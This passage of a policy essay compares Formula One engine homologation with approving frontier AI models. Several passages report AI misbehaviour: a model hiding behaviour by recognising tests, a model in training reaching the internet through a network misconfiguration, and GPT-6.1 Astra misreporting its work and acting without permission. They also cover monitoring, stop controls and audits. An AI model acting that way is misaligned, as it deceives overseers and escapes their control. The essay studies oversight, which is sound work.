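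### Upgrades for manufacturers that fall behind

A freeze could leave a manufacturer with a bad engine for years, so the FIA compares the petrol engines three times a season and gives extra help to any manufacturer at least 2% behind the best. *What is F1's 'ADUO' engine upgrade system* and *Honda gets extra F1 power unit help* give the scale of this help for 2026.

| Gap to the best engine | Extra upgrades, this season and next | Extra spending allowed per period | Extra test hours per period |
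|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | None | None | None |
| 2% to 4% | 1 and 1 | $3 million | 70 |
| 4% to 6% | 2 and 2 | $4.65 million | 110 |
| 6% to 8% | 2 and 2 | $6.35 million | 150 |
| 8% to 10% | 2 and 2 | $8 million | 190 |
| 10% or more | 2 and 2 | $11 million, plus up to $8 million in 2026 only | 230 |

The FIA found that Red Bull had the best engine. Mercedes received one upgrade per season, and Ferrari, Audi and Honda received two. Red Bull disputed the result because its engine stayed frozen while its rivals improved theirs (Cobb, 2026, *FIA reveals latest ADUO results in final review of 2026 F1 season*). A manufacturer that qualifies for upgrades can also improve its battery and electric motor, although the FIA measures only the petrol engine.

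The manufacturers helped cause this trouble when, according to RacingNews365, they rejected a more complicated index and chose horsepower as the only benchmark. Ferrari had given up some power for a smaller turbocharger that made its car faster over a lap, so the index counted a deliberate choice as a weakness. Outsiders can't settle the argument because, as TSN reports, the FIA keeps its measurements confidential. The FIA stands by its findings but is open to changing the method.

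An AI regulator that gave extra upgrades to developers with low scores would have the same arguments, as well as the ranking problem of a sliding scale for compute. The exception for reliability and safety is more useful to copy. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an approved model should be able to repair it quickly, provided an inspector checks that the repair has not also made the model more capable.

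### A safety part that every car must carry

The halo is a titanium frame above the cockpit that protects the driver's head. The FIA made it compulsory in 2018, although many drivers and fans disliked it. It adds weight to every car, so it works like Schelling's compulsory helmet, except that the FIA specifies the design instead of leaving it to each team.

The FIA knew what the halo was for, and during development engineers fired a 20 kg wheel at prototypes at 225 km/h to see whether the frame would stop it. In Bahrain in 2020, Romain Grosjean's car went through a steel barrier and caught fire. He had opposed the halo but afterwards credited it with saving his life.

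A few AI safeguards are specific enough to make compulsory in the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a control room that can stop a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order. A regulator could require every frontier developer to have a similar control, and an inspector could test it by ordering a stop without warning and timing the response. This would be nearly as simple as weighing a car.

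These measures limit what a misbehaving model can do, but they do not show whether a model will misbehave, and a more capable model might find a way around them.

### What an AI developer would submit

The steps of engine approval all have an AI counterpart, but each is harder to carry out.

| Step | For an engine | For an AI model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | A dossier of parts | Weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and training records | The dossier contains the developer's most valuable secrets |
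| Test | Compare with written rules | Test dangerous abilities and behaviour, and try to break the safeguards | No list of tests covers every danger |
| Seal | Keep a reference engine | Keep a copy of the approved weights and settings | The same weights can behave differently with new tools |
| Change | Allow listed upgrades | Allow repairs and minor changes, and retest after larger ones | A small change can have large effects |
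| Inspect | Check the engine at a race | Check the system in daily use | Much of the use is private |

A model's weights are relatively easy to identify. A program can turn the file containing them into a short string of characters called a hash, which almost certainly changes if even one number in the file does. An auditor can therefore record the hash of an approved model and later check that the developer is running the same file. But compressing a model to run it more cheaply also changes the hash, perhaps with little effect on behaviour. And the hash stays the same if the developer gives the model a web browser, new instructions or more time to think.

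GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that those additions matter a great deal. The approval should cover the whole system: the weights, the standing instructions, the tools and permissions, the limit on computing per task, and the filters that block dangerous requests. Testing every version would be impossible, because even 20 optional tools can be combined in more than a million ways. A regulator could instead approve the most powerful combination a developer intends to allow and test some weaker ones.

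It would also have to decide which changes need a new approval. Further training should count as a change by default, because it can alter behaviour nobody meant to change. Adding a tool that lets the model act in a new place, such as a bank account or the company's own training system, should count too. Corrections to the wording of instructions could be recorded without a new approval, unless spot checks found a difference. An auditor could ask the sealed copy and the working system the same questions and investigate if their answers differed.

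Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must already revise its safety reports when further training changes a model's capabilities or when new connections to other software increase the risk. It must also reconsider the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The two triggers for revision are a reasonable definition of change, though OpenAI makes the first judgement about whether the risk has risen.

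### A specification that nobody can complete

An engine that satisfies every article of the rules is legal by definition, but an AI model could pass every test in a rulebook and still be dangerous, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it might do harm. "Does not deceive its users" is a good requirement, but it is much less precise than a dimension of 950 mm, and an inspector can observe only some of a model's answers.

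Rare failures make this worse. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. An inspector who tries 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The inspector would need to try about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the same failure rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times daily. Even 30,000 clean results are reassuring only if the tests resemble the model's real work.

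Engineers in other industries handle incomplete rules with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The developer has to state what could go wrong, explain why its safeguards are good enough and supply the evidence. The inspector then looks for gaps. Formula One also expects a team to satisfy the FIA that its car is legal, but a developer making a safety case has to do much more, since it must also defend its choice of which dangers to consider.

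This suits AI better than a checklist, but the result depends heavily on the inspector. An inspector who knows less about the model than its makers do might be convinced by a poor argument.

### Cars that passed the test and polluted on the road

Volkswagen showed how a manufacturer can defeat an approval test. Its engineers wrote software that compared a diesel car's steering, speed and other conditions with the pattern of the official laboratory test. If the conditions matched, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it often emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars had such software.

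The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads. They put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and measured emissions roughly 5 to 35 times the American limit. They published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but regulators found that the repairs made little difference. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015.

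The end of the Volkswagen case is a good argument for homologation. The regulators' test had failed for years, but they could eventually demand the truth because Volkswagen needed their approval again every year. An AI regulator would have similar power over a developer if it approved each new model, but not if it only published advice.

AI models can often recognise when someone is testing them. This may be a harder problem than Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because a model could learn to behave better in tests without any engineer intending it, leaving investigators no cheating code to find. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which they would stop.

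After the Volkswagen scandal, Europe added tests with portable instruments on real roads to its approval of new cars. The equivalent for AI would be to examine a model's ordinary work. Auditors could take a random sample of internal tasks and look for deception or attempts to get around restrictions. They would need records that neither the developer nor the model could alter, which OpenAI also recommends keeping. Customers' conversations are more private, so auditors might have to use software that searches them and reveals only suspicious cases.

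### When the inspection should take place

A racing car can do little harm to other teams before it reaches the track, so the FIA can approve it shortly before the season. An AI model can be dangerous during training. Approval could come before training, before employees use the model for their own work, or before customers get it.

| Approval before | What an inspector can examine | What the approval cannot prevent |
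|---|---|---|
| A training run | Containment, monitoring, training plans and earlier models | Abilities in the new model that nobody predicted |
| Internal use | The trained model, with the tools that employees would give it | Escapes and attacks during training |
| Public release | The model, its public safeguards and records of internal use | Anything that happens inside the company first |

Approval before release, like a cap on releases, would not stop a company from using its best model to build the next one. It also would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face or the incident behind OpenAI's September pause. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model still in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access, and that the pause that followed lasted 11 days.

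OpenAI's rules used to focus on release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models of High capability, but required them during development only for models at the more dangerous Critical level. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to internal ones.

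In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines did not cover internal use or release, but in November OpenAI described safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment.

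A model changes throughout training, so inspectors who examined it on the first day would learn little about the model that exists two months later. A regulator would need several checks during a long run, perhaps whenever its compute doubled or a test score passed a set level. Delays at these points would be expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each (again, invented figures), leaving them idle for the FIA's 14 days would cost $67 million. The developer could reduce the loss by using many of them to serve customers in the meantime, and inspectors who already worked inside the company could decide faster.

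OpenAI went further at the end of November, hours after Amodei set out his proposals for a law. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The proposal combines a capability cap with homologation, because a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improved.

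The weak point is measurement. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

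### A model that failed its maker's inspection

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable public model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

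A developer can therefore find serious faults before release and act on them, even when doing so hurts its own interests. The inspectors compared the new model with the old one, much as the FIA compares an engine with its sealed reference. This method is practical when there is no complete specification, but it shows only whether a model has become worse. If the old model was already unsafe, the new one could match it and still be unsafe.

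The decision is weaker evidence that companies will hold back a model that customers want. Altman described it as a normal product decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is both dangerous and a poor product. The harder case would be a model that customers found excellent but that was dangerous in some way they did not notice.

OpenAI also hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. This is like rebuilding a rejected engine around the same block, which is fine if an inspector treats the result as new. But employees could still use a model that is kept from the public, so a regulator should refuse approval for particular uses, not just for a product's name.

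### Who inspects AI models now

Several kinds of inspection exist or are on the way, though none yet gives an outsider the FIA's power to refuse a design.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. METR has researchers at Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups can get unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for models that might secretly work against their developers. The announcement came soon after California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that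 showed a loss of control.

This is far better access than evaluators had in the summer. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. The new arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But OpenAI's own safety bodies still review whether a model may move to the next stage, so the outside evaluators can warn the company, but its management and board still decide.

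The companies are also planning their own inspection body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's name and reports that it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to start it by early 2027 without government oversight.

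FINRA is a misleading model in that respect. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary body would have neither mandatory membership nor government supervision. 李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planned authority would accredit auditors and support outside tests before release, but that its founders have not decided whether it would run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside its first round of assessments.

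State governments have begun to create a market for auditors. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. An audit can establish whether a company followed its safety policy, which makes broken promises easier to punish. But a yearly audit would come too late to serve as approval for a new model, because a company can develop several models in a year. OpenAI had a candidate to replace GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it.

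OpenAI's position on compulsory approval is unclear. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Yet the international standards OpenAI has proposed would not automatically create licences or reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. The two positions are compatible, since Congress could require such reviews domestically, but a company can support mandatory rules without accepting an inspector with the power to refuse approval.

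In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international organisation would inspect countries instead of companies and certify those that regulated AI to an agreed standard. Participating countries would refuse imports that contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI needs. The governing body of athletics similarly suspended Russia's whole federation instead of trying to catch every athlete who had doped.

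The scheme would give a country a commercial reason to police its own developers, and international inspectors would not have to examine every model. But it would depend on honest national inspectors, as athletics did in Moscow. A country with a large home market might decide to do without the certificate. Trade restrictions would also do little about a model that a company or an army used only internally, and the proposal excludes military AI by design.

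### Whether a regulator should steer innovation

In its July article, Chatham House argued that financial regulators should learn from how the FIA directs innovation. The FIA does not assume that every new technology benefits the sport. In 1994 it banned electronic driver aids, for safety and because they made the driver less important. In 2026 it required fully sustainable fuel, so engineers now compete to make engines that run well on it. The article suggests that financial regulators could block some inventions, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), and push banks towards better cybersecurity.

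Part of this reasoning applies well to AI. Developers compete on whatever the rules and customers reward, so a rule can make them compete on safety. OpenAI proposes that the conditions for its first capability threshold focus on whether people can monitor a model. If every developer had to pass a demanding monitoring test before making its models more capable, companies would have a strong reason to invent better monitoring methods, much as engine makers had to master the new fuel. The article also suggests that regulators could use AI to collect far more information at little cost to companies, which would help with inspecting AI too.

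The FIA's freedom to ban technology is harder to copy. When it banned driver aids, spectators lost nothing they badly needed. An AI regulator could seldom remove a dangerous ability without losing a useful one, because the skill that finds a weakness in a bank's software also helps the bank repair it. The FIA can correct a bad rule the following season, but people could die while a medical system is wrongly blocked, and one that is wrongly permitted could do permanent harm.

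Chatham House supports its case with the fall in driver deaths during races, from 12 between 1970 and 1999 to one since 2000. The halo can't explain most of this fall, because the only fatal crash since 2000 happened in 2014, four years before the halo became compulsory. Better tracks, stronger cockpits and faster medical care had already produced much of the improvement. The FIA improved all of these by studying crashes, and an AI regulator can learn from small accidents in the same way. It could not rely on that method for a loss of control over AI, which might happen only once.

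The article also favours faster penalties with fewer grounds for appeal. Speed would be valuable in AI too, but the European Court of Justice insisted on effective review when it judged football's rules, and an AI regulator would make more mistakes than a racing inspector because its evidence is less certain. The regulator could suspend a model immediately and hear the appeal within days. Chatham House acknowledges that regulators might blame their caution on international competition, lobbying and a lack of resources. International competition is a strong excuse in AI, because a developer whose model fails inspection in one country may have a rival in another that nobody inspects.
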